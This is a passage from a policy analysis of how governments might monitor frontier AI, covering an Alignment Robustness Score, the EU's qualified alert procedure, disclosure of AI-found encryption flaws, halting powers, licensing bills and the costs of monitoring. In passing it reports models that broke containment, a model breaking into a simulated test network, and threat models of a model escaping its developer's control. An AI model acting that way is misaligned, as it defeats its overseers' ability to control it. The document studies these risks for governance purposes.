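The Alignment Robustness Score (ARS) runs from 0 to 1. It measures how consistently a model refuses dangerous requests, follows its rules and limits its use of tools, both under deliberate attack and during long tasks.

These measures would trigger safeguards automatically. Mehta's hypothetical agent has 588 weighted hours of testing and an ARS of 0.62, below the strictest tier's minimums of 1,000 and 0.75. Its developer would have to isolate it further from the network, give it no new users or tools, and arrange independent tests. The agent could no longer send code to the systems that build the company's products until after an independent audit. These requirements go well beyond warning. Mehta wants to start with a voluntary pilot that could later become law, in which case the audit rule would come close to licensing.

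Mehta calls the access weights placeholders, leaves the thresholds for a pilot to settle, and reports no experiments, so nobody knows whether these numbers are right. The proposed test is a series of exercises, such as a staged theft from a laboratory, in which observers would time how long the coordinator took to sort reports and count how many of the recommended fixes developers adopted.

Banking history suggests that companies would also try to manipulate the scores. Banks chose favourable assumptions when they estimated their own risks, and regulators eventually ruled that a bank's estimate could not fall below 72.5% of the standard one. Mehta proposes standard scoring tables and outside audits for the same reason. But auditors would find AI capability harder to check than a bank's accounts. A central bank can also rescue a financial system after its buffers fail, while nobody could do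 the same if a misaligned model spread.

### The European Union's qualified alert

The EU already has a formal warning procedure. Its AI Act created a scientific panel that can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 experts in June 2026. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) lets members prepare an alert without waiting for a request, but requires a majority, 31 of the 60, to support it.

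The panel may issue an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at the level of the whole Union, or that it meets the legal test for "systemic risk", which brings extra duties on safety and security. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the law presumes that a model has the capabilities needed to meet this test if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. An alert could therefore draw attention to a dangerous model that falls below it. The alert must name a contact at the developer and set out the facts and the panel's reasons.

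The AI Office can ask for more information if an alert is incomplete. Once the alert is complete, the office has two weeks to decide whether to demand information, evaluate the model or ask the developer for changes. It must inform the AI Board, which represents the member states, before doing any of these. If it chooses none of them, it closes the alert. Recital 163, an explanatory passage in the Act, describes alerts as triggering follow-ups such as investigations. But Article 90, the operative text, provides only that the Commission "may" use its powers, so the Commission has to consider an alert but doesn't have to act on it.

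Two weeks is a short time for a regulator to decide on an alert, but a model can be released before the decision comes. AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra on 13 November 2026, a few days before the model's launch. If the panel had sent an alert that day, the AI Office could have taken until 27 November to decide, and the model would by then have been public for more than a week.

The panel may also lack the information it needs. Its members cannot work for an AI provider or have a contract with one, which protects their independence but excludes the people who know the newest models best. The member leading a task needs the support of a third of the panel to request a developer's documents, and the AI Office can still refuse the request as unnecessary or too broad.

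There was no public sign of a qualified alert by late November 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, reports that the panel had contributed questions for OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models broke containment, but it mentions no alert. One could still have been issued, because the regulation does not expressly require anyone to publish alerts. It also does not require the AI Office to tell the AI Board about an alert that the office closes without acting.

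The AI Office can also act without an alert. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. An alert is useful mainly because it forces the office to make a decision by a deadline.

An alert goes to a regulator with considerable power. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that since 2 August the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The procedure helps defenders less. A hospital trying to protect its network would hear nothing unless the AI Office or someone else passed on the warning. European banks received more direct advice. In 2026 the European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for threats to the EU's financial system, urged its members to consider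 how frontier models could affect financial institutions. It cited the European Central Bank, which had asked the largest banks to assess the threat and draw up a plan by 31 October.

### Who should hear a warning that could help attackers

Private disclosure works well when a few people can fix a problem for everyone, as when a software maker repairs its own program. But the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in December 2026 lay in the underlying mathematics, so no company could repair them by issuing an update. Every organisation that used the affected encryption would have to replace it, and a warning to all of them could not have stayed secret. Even the two companies that found the weaknesses did not expect to finish replacing their own affected encryption until the first half of 2027, according to Anthropic.

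US agencies published the advice and withheld the method, but their messages were confusing. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026) reports that on 2 December three agencies, including the NSA, saw no immediate and widespread threat, while a separate NSA notice that day described "a significant threat". The two statements may not have conflicted, since the wording quoted in Tangermann's *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (2026) suggests that the NSA was also counting older worries about quantum computers. Few readers could have worked this out. The companies' own statement three days later did not name the affected algorithms, which kept useful information from attackers but left defenders unsure what to replace first. Bitcoin's users, for example, could not tell whether the mathematics behind its signatures was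 affected.

The best choice depends on who has to make the repair, how long it takes, and how soon attackers would find the weakness anyway. Suppose a repair takes six months, and attackers would need a year to find the weakness on their own but only two months if a public warning told them it existed. If the government can privately warn everyone who has to make the repair, they will finish six months before attackers find the weakness.

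Now suppose that the government can privately reach the operators of only a fifth of the systems. The other four-fifths will stay vulnerable until somebody tells their operators. An immediate public warning would leave every system open to attack from the end of the second month to the end of the sixth. It would be better to warn the operators of the most important fifth privately at once, and the public four months later. The important systems would then be safe just as the attackers became ready, and the rest would be open to attack for four months.

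In practice, nobody knows these numbers, and a private warning may leak. The attackers' year could also be much shorter, since a rival laboratory might find the same weaknesses at any time. Secrecy helps most when defenders use the time to make repairs.

Official secrecy can also stop information from reaching defenders. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence and security publication, warns that knowledge of how hostile groups seek and use dangerous AI capabilities will stay highly classified, and that trust between government and companies will be hard to build. An engineer without a security clearance may then receive an urgent instruction with no explanation, and may struggle to justify the expense to an employer.

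A government may have its own reasons for keeping a finding secret. The NSA protects American systems and also spies on foreign ones, so a weakness in widely used encryption could be valuable to it. The United States uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it for government use. Kraprayoon and colleagues count this process among the existing parts of a warning system. Mehta warns that officials could use a reporting system to spy on companies' capabilities or punish companies that fell out of favour. Mehta would limit by law what officials may do with the reports, create an oversight board, and make the scheme expire unless legislators renewed it.

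Confidential warnings are especially hard to defend when the danger is loss of control. A warning about cyberattacks can go to thousands of organisations that can each protect themselves. But if a model seems likely to escape its developer's control, O'Brien and colleagues expect the developer to respond first, by containing the model or shutting it down. A confidential warning might then go back to the company that reported the problem, and the public would not know whether the company acted on it. Mehta proposes that an independent working group handle such reports, but in a voluntary pilot the group could not make the company follow its advice.

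## The case that monitoring needs the power to stop development

If a developer is warned that its model may escape its control and carries on anyway, an agency that can only monitor and warn cannot stop the work. Some critics therefore want governments to have that power. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups wrote to the leaders of the US Senate that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". They asked for compulsory independent audits, and for safety standards that the government would set and enforce.

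### Why warnings may fail in a race

The argument holds even if companies are responsible and believe the warning. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, described AI developers as locked in "an extremely intense, multilayered commercial and geopolitical race", in which his own company is among the leaders. A company in that race may want to slow down but expect to fall too far behind if it does so alone.

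Suppose an agency warns two companies about a kind of model that both are about to train. Pausing would cost each of them $1 billion. If either company trains the model, both can expect to lose $5 billion from the resulting harm, and a company that trains alone also takes $3 billion of business from its rival. The results for each company, in billions of dollars, are:

| | Rival pauses | Rival trains |
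|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | −1 | −9 |
| Company trains | −2 | −5 |

A company does better by making the same choice it expects its rival to make, whether that is to pause or to train. With these numbers, a company should pause only if it is more than 80% sure that its rival will too. It is harder to be that sure with more rivals. If a company has four rivals, each with an independent 90% chance of pausing, the chance that all four pause is only 66%. If more than $4 billion of business were at stake, each company would do better by training, whatever its rival did.

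An order that binds every company removes the fear of pausing alone, which a warning can't do. Many people in the industry seem to want something like this. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement in July asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development.

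Companies sometimes slow down without an order. OpenAI paused its training run, and Anthropic announced a delay in November. Each company chose its own terms, so these cases are weak evidence of how a company would respond to a warning it disagreed with. An American order would leave Chinese developers free to continue, and the US government could then face the same choice as the companies in the example.

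A warning also takes time to work. With a few months' notice of a new cyberattack capability, defenders can repair their systems. But if the danger is that a model will speed up the building of its successors, outsiders may have nothing to repair. In that case only the developer can act, and it may have a strong commercial reason to keep using the model.

### How governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

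In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments could still restrain AI development later, leaving open whether they should do so now. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, thinks governments could lose this ability without noticing.

The main reason to give monitors the power to stop development is that training a model takes far more hardware than running it. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but only a few to run. A government can therefore concentrate on a small number of large data centres before training, but afterwards it may have to watch any small cluster that could hold a copy. The leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines. Nobody yet knows how to prove to a rival state that every copy is gone. Barnett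 concludes that governments should prevent the training of a catastrophically dangerous model, because they may be unable to contain it later.

Barnett's definition of "catastrophically dangerous" covers models that could cause a catastrophe themselves, models that could greatly help someone build such a system, and models that people could modify to do either. A model that automates AI research could therefore qualify even if it had no skill with weapons.

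Barnett wants governments to act before AI takes over AI research. Fairly few people can advance the frontier today. A government could keep track of them and interview them about their work, and any government would struggle to recruit many of them into a secret programme without being noticed. Such measures would be far less effective once AI systems could do the research. Those systems could also find better methods simply by running, without another large training run for inspectors to detect. Companies may be more willing to build AI that automates research than a model that can design weapons, because the danger may be less obvious.

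Better training methods also make any limit on training compute less effective over time. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model now takes 100,000 chips to train. After about four years at the slow rate, or a little over one year at the fast rate, 1,000 chips could train an equally capable model in the same time. A government could keep lowering its limit, but it would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually ordinary computers.

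Barnett lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Five are almost impossible to reverse: continued progress in algorithms, new ways of building AI, and the creation, public release or independent spread of a dangerous model. Six would be difficult to reverse, including the spread of untracked chips and society's growing dependence on AI. The remaining four are reversible, including companies' political influence and states' refusal to let rivals inspect them.

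To keep the option open, Barnett wants governments to:

- find out where AI chips are, at home and abroad, and build location tracking into new ones;
- keep chip production in few hands, partly through export controls on manufacturing equipment;
- develop ways to tell whether chips are training a model or only running one;
- require developers to report capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware, with particular attention to automated research;
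- share information with rival powers, above all between the United States and China.

Governments could add outside audits, interviews with staff, and resident inspectors like those of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, who work at nuclear plants.

Most of this is monitoring, but some of it restricts what people may do. Barnett would limit small buyers' direct purchases of chips, though they could rent computing power from large data centres instead. New chips would have to confirm their location to work. Barnett calls the costs relatively small, but they might not seem small to a university that wants its own machines.

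The plan also would not slow progress in algorithms, which Barnett considers almost irreversible, so the ability to restrain AI would keep shrinking even if governments adopted all five measures. Barnett accepts that nobody can see a "point of no return" in advance and takes this as a reason to act early. That is a good reason for light precautions such as reporting, but a weaker one for more burdensome measures, because the same uncertainty means that nobody can say how much time they would gain.

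### Monitoring that verifies a ban

Monitoring has a different purpose in proposals for an international halt. Barnett describes one, based on an agreement Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025. States would ban training above a compute limit, move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track new chips from the factory. They would also restrict research that could weaken the limit, such as work on training a model across many small sites. People could keep using existing models.

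Inspectors under such an agreement would mainly check whether anyone had trained a model above the limit. They would not have to judge how dangerous the model was, as testers at AISI and CAISI do. But they would need much greater certainty, because a state that suspected its rival of cheating might resume its own training. They might even need access to military sites. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START arms treaties, despite deep distrust. If states did not trust the monitoring of chips, they could as a last resort switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm it, but they would then lose the use of existing models too.

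Successfully verifying a ban would show little about whether warnings work. Even if inspectors are very good at detecting secret training runs, a developer may still ignore official advice about a lawful one.

### A standards body that could become compulsory

Hassabis's proposal, published in July 2026, would create an American standards body resembling the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices US stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). AI companies would provide most of the money. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* reports that Hassabis wanted a majority of the board to be independent.

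The body would set benchmark scores above which a model counted as "frontier". At first, developers would voluntarily share frontier models up to 30 days before release, to be tested for skills such as cyberattack and tendencies such as deception. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", all frontier models, including foreign and open ones, would have to pass them before release in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the danger became serious enough.

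The plan would therefore start as monitoring and become licensing. Hassabis hoped to have the body running by the end of the year, but he set no date for compulsory testing and did not say who would decide when the tests were good enough. A company that disliked the tests could keep arguing that they were not ready. The reviews would also happen before release, whereas Barnett's most urgent concern is a model that a developer uses internally for AI research and may never release.

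Other company leaders have made similar proposals. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Hassabis, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI all favour outside testing and a body that can limit access to systems it considers too dangerous. Amodei prefers a government agency like the Federal Aviation Administration. Their support makes a law more likely, though not necessarily a strict one. In October someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) that the bill would make preventing the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it already was.

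### Three bills in Congress

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three broad bills on frontier AI, none of which is law. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, revised the FRONTIER Act, which she and Republican Jay Obernolte had introduced in July. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. The SAFE AI Act, from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, is still a discussion draft. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), but they differ on who tests the models and what a developer must do before release.

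| Bill | Who tests models | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR | Independent verification organisations | Government approval |
| SAFE AI (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Compliance with government safety standards |

Despite its name, the MONITOR Act would set up a licensing regime. Schiff had earlier argued for better information. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, written in September, he praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies to evaluate and report risks, and he wanted the law to require them at every company.

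The revised FRONTIER Act is closer to monitoring backed by a reserve power to stop development. Under the July version, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model after finding in writing that it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The secretary could also issue a provisional order on a preliminary finding. Congress's auditors would report every year on whether the testing organisations were still independent of the AI industry.

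The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Its evaluators would test models before both internal use and release. Companies would have to adopt safety frameworks and report incidents, with civil penalties for violations, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require "meaningful human oversight" of the work. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research, the step that Barnett most wants governments to anticipate.

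Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months. If frontier capabilities kept doubling every four months, the rate AISI estimated in 2026, they would grow more than twentyfold in that time. The power to issue emergency halts would begin almost immediately, so for more than a year the Commerce Secretary might be able to stop a model without having the evaluators who could best judge whether to stop it. In the meantime, officials would probably depend on the voluntary testing that the bill's supporters consider inadequate.

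### When a reserve power is enough

Much of what these proposals seek does not require the power to halt development. With access to the right information, officials can count chips, test models, receive incident reports and warn defenders. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a narrower bill, concentrates on this kind of monitoring and would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems can research and develop their successors by themselves.

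The case for blocking a model's release depends on whether the developer could withdraw the model later. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it if something goes wrong, so a government could allow the release and keep an emergency power in case the company refused to act. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can keep a copy. An order to withdraw them would come too late, so a government that fears an open release has to be able to block it in advance.

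Internal use of a model for AI research is a harder case. A developer can switch the model off, but it can't undo the discoveries the model has already made, and officials may not know anything has changed. A reserve power could be enough here if officials received frequent reports or had someone on site. Otherwise, they might learn of the danger only when the company announced its next model.

The case for advance approval of training depends on how much certainty a government wants. If it must prove to rival states that no copy of a dangerous model exists, it has to prevent the training. If it only wants to stop an American company from using the model, it could let the training finish, inspect the company and order it to keep the model locked away. This would be riskier, because someone might already have stolen a copy, but developers could start many harmless training runs without waiting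 for approval.

Emergency powers have their own weaknesses. A danger that grows in small steps may never look "imminent", and officials may hesitate to halt a product that millions of people use. Unless government evaluators run the tests, a developer may also avoid those that could lead to a halt. But officials without a defined power may improvise one, as they did in June 2026 when they used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models. Some lawmakers want to define the power in advance. Representative Ted Lieu's bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

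### The lack of a standard to pass

Opponents of approval rules reply that regulators need a good test before they can sensibly require models to pass one. Former AI officials from the NSA and NIST and a co-author make this point in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, writing that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". Models soon reach the top scores on existing tests, testers often leave out how uncertain their results are, and a certificate can go out of date when the developer changes the system. The former officials and their co-author still want a regulator, and urge the government to keep AI companies' money away from the people who define what "safe" means.

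Poor tests do more damage when a release depends on them. Suppose 10 of every 200 models are dangerous, and a test detects 90% of the dangerous ones but wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. It would flag 9 dangerous models and 19 safe ones. The 19 false alarms would waste some people's time if the government used the test only to issue warnings. But if models had to pass the test before release, the government would block 19 harmless products, and the one dangerous model the test missed would go on sale with the government's endorsement.

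Barnett agrees that it is hard to translate benchmark results into a level of risk, but draws the opposite conclusion. If nobody can tell which models are safe, a government may prefer to block too many. Whether this is reasonable depends mostly on how bad the worst outcome could be. Delaying nineteen products may be justified if it prevents a catastrophe, but probably not if it only prevents nine minor security problems.

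An approval rule also needs enough staff to apply it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which reviewed OpenAI's proposals for federal law, warned that a testing requirement would have real force only if CAISI could keep pace with every frontier release. If five companies each released four models a year and each review took 30 days, CAISI would have fewer than two reviews under way on average. If it also had to review a new internal version from each company every month, that average would rise to between six and seven, and developers would spend much of the year waiting.

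### Legal obstacles in the United States

An agency cannot require approval for AI models unless Congress has given it that authority. Giving a private standards body this power would also be difficult, because the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and supervise them, according to Fortune (2026), and its expertise is in financial markets. Courts have also questioned how much power such organisations may use. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI body that could keep a model off the market might need a government agency to review each refusal before it took effect.

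Rules that require permission to publish also raise free-speech problems. American courts are especially suspicious of "prior restraint", in which the government stops someone from publishing instead of punishing them afterwards. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that export licensing of encryption source code was an unlawful prior restraint, but the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case and never settled the question. A company could make a similar argument against a ban on publishing model weights or a research paper. Its argument would be weaker against a rule on how it runs a model in its own data centre, because running a model looks more like operating a machine than speaking.

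The government cannot easily get around this by declaring AI research secret. The 2009 executive order on classification covers only information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls, and it excludes basic scientific research not clearly related to national security. Nuclear weapons are an exception because the Atomic Energy Act treats information about their design as secret even when private citizens work it out themselves. Congress has passed no such law for AI. The Invention Secrecy Act lets officials keep a patent application secret, but a company can avoid this by not applying.

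Officials can classify their own test results more easily, and may often want to, because the results could help an attacker. But a company that lost permission to release its model might not be able to see the evidence against it, which would make the decision hard to challenge in court.

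## The case that monitoring itself burdens research

Opponents of licensing often accept monitoring as the milder option. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that some safety policies would cut risk "without meaningfully impacting innovation". Sceptics doubt that monitoring is so harmless. They give six reasons, though few sceptics hold all six.

### The cost of reporting

In September 2024 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a reporting rule (Federal Register, 2024). Anyone planning to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations in the next six months, or to acquire a very large computing cluster, would have had to notify the bureau every quarter. They would then have had 30 days to answer the bureau's questions about security, testing and ownership. The bureau expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies, all "well-resourced",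 and to take new respondents a total of 5,000 hours a year.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a business lobby, took this to mean at most 333 hours per company and replied that its members expected to need more. But 333 is the lowest average the estimate allows. If only five companies had to report, they would spend an average of 1,000 hours each. CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, said quarterly reports would also burden the officials who had to read them, and asked for one or two a year.

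A frontier developer would hardly notice such costs. Even if 15 companies each needed ten times the bureau's estimate, the work would occupy fewer than two full-time employees at each company. At a startup with 20 staff, that would be about 8% of total staff time. Perault argues in *AI Model Facts* that disclosure laws in general weigh more heavily on small companies. He works for Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that backs AI startups and would gain from lighter rules. He also objects on constitutional grounds, citing a federal appeals court's finding that California could not make companies assess the risk that their services would expose children to harmful material. The court held that free-speech limits apply even if only the government sees the disclosure. Perault thinks requirements to forecast AI risk would fail for the same reason, but requirements to disclose plain facts,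 such as a model's release date, would not.

In open projects, it can also be unclear who must report what. Mozilla (2024), which makes the Firefox browser, asked what duties a volunteer would have to the government if an open-source project they helped with grew past the threshold. The volunteer might not know who had started the project or what was planned next. Mozilla warned of a "chilling effect" if the rule left such people unsure of their duties. In the Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024), the policy analyst Hodan Omaar pointed out that it is often unclear who "owns" an open model, so a duty to report ownership could discourage people from contributing.

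If these critics are right, monitoring would lead small developers to spend a noticeable share of their time on reports, open projects would lose contributors, and some developers would keep their models just below the threshold. The 2024 proposal produced no evidence of these effects, because President Trump revoked the order behind it in January 2025.

The obvious remedy is to exempt small developers, but the sceptics disagree about how to define them. Omaar wanted a threshold based on performance, because an efficient model can be more dangerous than a larger one. That would identify dangerous models more reliably, but it could also cover the small open projects she wanted to protect. *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* (Appenzeller and Perault, 2025) proposes exempting companies with low sales, since a startup may spend heavily on training before it earns anything.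 This might also exempt a company that built a dangerous model and used it only internally. Ball and the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025) proposed regulating large developers as companies instead of regulating each model. This would spare the volunteer in Mozilla's example, unless the government treated the project itself as a developer.

### The danger of keeping records

A company that tests its product creates evidence for the people it may later harm. Ramakrishnan explains in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that test records can help injured people prove what caused their injury. The records can also show that the company knew of the danger, which exposes it to punitive damages on top of compensation.

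Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has a serious flaw. If it does not test the model, a flaw would have a 50% chance of leading to a lawsuit that costs $40 million, so the expected cost is $2 million. If it does test the model, it will find any flaw and can fix it well enough to halve the chance of a lawsuit. But a jury would award $100 million because the company had known of the danger, so the expected cost rises to $2.5 million, plus the cost of the test. The company saves money by not testing, even though testing would halve the danger.

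This incentive comes from lawsuits, which people can bring whether or not a government monitors AI. Monitoring would strengthen it if official files gave plaintiffs or prosecutors evidence that they could not otherwise get. Companies might then run fewer tests or not write down the results. Tests that were never run are hard to count, but government testers could record how often they find a serious danger that the developer had never looked for. If such findings became more common after a reporting duty began, the sceptics would have a good case.

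One remedy is to limit how anyone may use the reports. If the jury in the example could not hear about the test, the award would stay at $40 million, and testing would cut the expected cost to $1 million. Under the weaker 2024 proposal, the bureau promised to keep companies' answers confidential, but that would not obviously stop a court from ordering a company to hand over its own copies. Stronger limits would encourage testing but deny evidence to injured people who needed it.

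Testing can also help a company in court. Ramakrishnan notes that OpenAI, when sued over a user's suicide, cited its safety testing as proof that it had taken reasonable care. He doubts that this gives developers enough incentive to test, and concludes that the law should require them to investigate the risks and give independent experts or officials the power to check that they do. His argument therefore counts against reducing monitoring, since a company gains nothing by avoiding a test that it has to run.

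### From advice to permission

Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) thinks a testing programme can become a licensing system without anyone openly deciding that it should. In ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), he welcomed the executive order of 2 June for rejecting licensing, but warned that its review process could "grow teeth later". The process relies on classified tests, and federal officials make the final decisions. A later administration could use it to pressure developers over lawful content or to delay tools that defenders need.

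Some of the order's other critics made the same point. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) says that the section that rules out licensing also "builds the scaffolding" for a compulsory system. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, offers China as a precedent. In 2022 China began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms, and a year later added security assessments for public AI services. Regulators then withheld approval until a model satisfied them on both safety and ideology.

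Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the White House, argued in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that by late June the American system was already licensing in practice. The Center for American Progress also came to call the framework voluntary "in name only". Ball complained, among other things, that nobody, including the officials in charge, knew what a company had to do to get approval. His full essay, in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, adds that developers earn back much of a model's cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up, so even a few weeks' delay is expensive.

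It is harder to show that the testing programme caused the slide. If it did, governments with testing bodies should adopt approval rules more often than other governments, and should rely on the test results when they refuse a release. Britain has tested models since 2023 without licensing any. The export-control order that froze Anthropic's models in June did not depend on CAISI. Ball's essay mentions reports that CAISI's staff were under a stop-work order for much of that period. If those reports are right, officials did not need a working test programme to restrict a model.

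The best protection is probably to separate the body that tests models and gives advice from the agencies that can block them. A law could bar the testing body from approving or refusing a release, and require any agency that wanted to stop a model to justify the decision under its own powers. Loesel favors a similar arrangement, in which CAISI would continue its voluntary tests and other agencies would gain no power to hold back a release. But an enforcement agency could still read the testing body's findings, so a developer that feared a ban might remain wary of the testers.

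### Who writes the tests

In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) asks who would decide whether a model is safe enough to help build its successor. Lorica, who writes the newsletter Gradient Flow, is cautious about new regulation but supports incident reports and independent testing. He expects government agencies to have trouble hiring enough experts and accepts that they will need technical help from AI companies, but he does not think the companies should write their own rules. Private testing firms might not solve the problem either. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and many bad securities received top ratings.

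Ball is more willing to begin with the companies' own rules. He calls the leading developers' safety frameworks the best available starting point for a standard, arguing that nobody else yet knows how to write a better one. Under his proposal, the government would certify private auditors to check whether each company followed its framework. Ball concedes that at first the auditors would only hold companies to rules the companies had written. He also disclosed that he was about to join OpenAI, whose framework is among those he recommends.

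Even testers the companies do not pay may have reasons to please them. Ramakrishnan observes that former employees of frontier developers founded many of the leading independent testing groups, and he thinks many of the experts in these groups probably still have a financial stake in those developers. The groups also need the developers' permission to examine the models.

Stout predicts a bottleneck that "only the best-capitalized incumbents can navigate". If official tests left out dangers that all the big developers shared, or failed a newcomer's equally safe model on a technicality, that would be better evidence that the leading companies had captured the testing process than if the tests merely resembled their practice. Such a resemblance would not prove capture, since those companies know more about testing than anyone else.

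Lorica would prefer testers modelled on Underwriters Laboratories, which has independent standards and long experience of studying how products fail. A legal right of access would also let testers criticise a company without losing access to its models. Biased tests, like other poor tests, do less damage when a release does not depend on them. Size thresholds could make the bias worse, however, because if only the biggest companies have to report, officials will learn most of what they know about AI from those companies.

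### Advice from divided experts

In 2023 the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed an international panel on AI safety modelled on the UN's climate panel, the IPCC. Omaar (2023), in a statement to a US Senate forum, doubted that the model would work for AI. She argued that climate scientists understand the main causes of warming well, but research on AI safety is young, so a panel might reach only "a brittle consensus in a thin research environment". She also noted concerns that its findings could become politicised. Castro, in *Policymakers Should Use the SETI Model to Prepare for AI Doomsday Scenarios*, also thought such a panel unlikely to give governments clear advice in time. Castro wrote for the Center for Data Innovation, which is part of Omaar's think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation.

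Both preferred an institute that would look for AGI much as the SETI Institute looks for signs of intelligent life in space. It would define AGI, develop tests for it, and plan whom to alert if someone built it. Companies could take part voluntarily, and whistleblowers could report results a company had hidden. The institute would itself be a monitoring and warning body. It might even face the problem Omaar saw in a panel, because experts disagree about what AGI is.

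The objection would hold if panels' reports came too late to use or were too cautious for ministers to draw any conclusion from them. Timing is a weakness, because an annual report would soon be out of date at the pace of progress AISI estimated in 2026. But governments can answer many practical questions without a consensus on AGI. People who disagree about the long-term danger can still agree, for example, that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's simulated network. A panel can record disagreements among experts, as the International AI Safety Report does, though officials then have to decide whom to believe.

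Giving a panel no role in enforcement might make it less political, since companies have less reason to fight a finding that carries no penalty. This would not fully solve the problem, because critics accuse the IPCC of being politicised even though it cannot punish anyone.

### Drawing governments into the race

Some people who fear an AI catastrophe have worried that government attention would speed up research, because officials who understood how powerful AI could become would want their own country to build it first. One forum writer had been slightly against talking to governments about AGI for this reason, but changed his mind after ChatGPT's success set off a race between companies anyway. He now thought governments offered one of the best chances of averting a disaster, and wanted them ready to act on an early warning. Another forum writer thought government control could reduce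 the number of AGI projects, but risked starting a race between states that have long distrusted each other.

The 2024 reporting proposal gives this worry some support. In the Federal Register, the bureau explained that companies' reports would help the government decide whether it needed to "stimulate development" of powerful models, and that it also wanted to make sure the defence industry could use them. The same reports would have covered tests of whether models could help with biological weapons or copy themselves. Officials looking for dangers would therefore have used the same information as those looking for military advantages.

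To confirm that monitoring speeds the race, researchers would have to show that monitors' reports led governments to provide more public money, award more military contracts or loosen rules more than they would have anyway. This would be difficult because officials also read the news and meet AI executives. Government money may also matter less than it once did. Ramakrishnan cites a report that big American technology companies would spend more than $700 billion on AI in 2026. A $35 billion government programme would add at most 5% to that. But a state can also speed up research by offering secret data or approving power plants quickly, and a public warning about one country's models may persuade a rival government to invest more in its own.

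The investor Marc Andreessen and others in the industry blamed people who had warned about AI for the government's restrictions in June 2026. Ball rejects this charge in his essay, arguing that the government was responding to progress in AI. If he is right, keeping quiet might not have prevented the restrictions, and officials would have been just as alarmed but less prepared.

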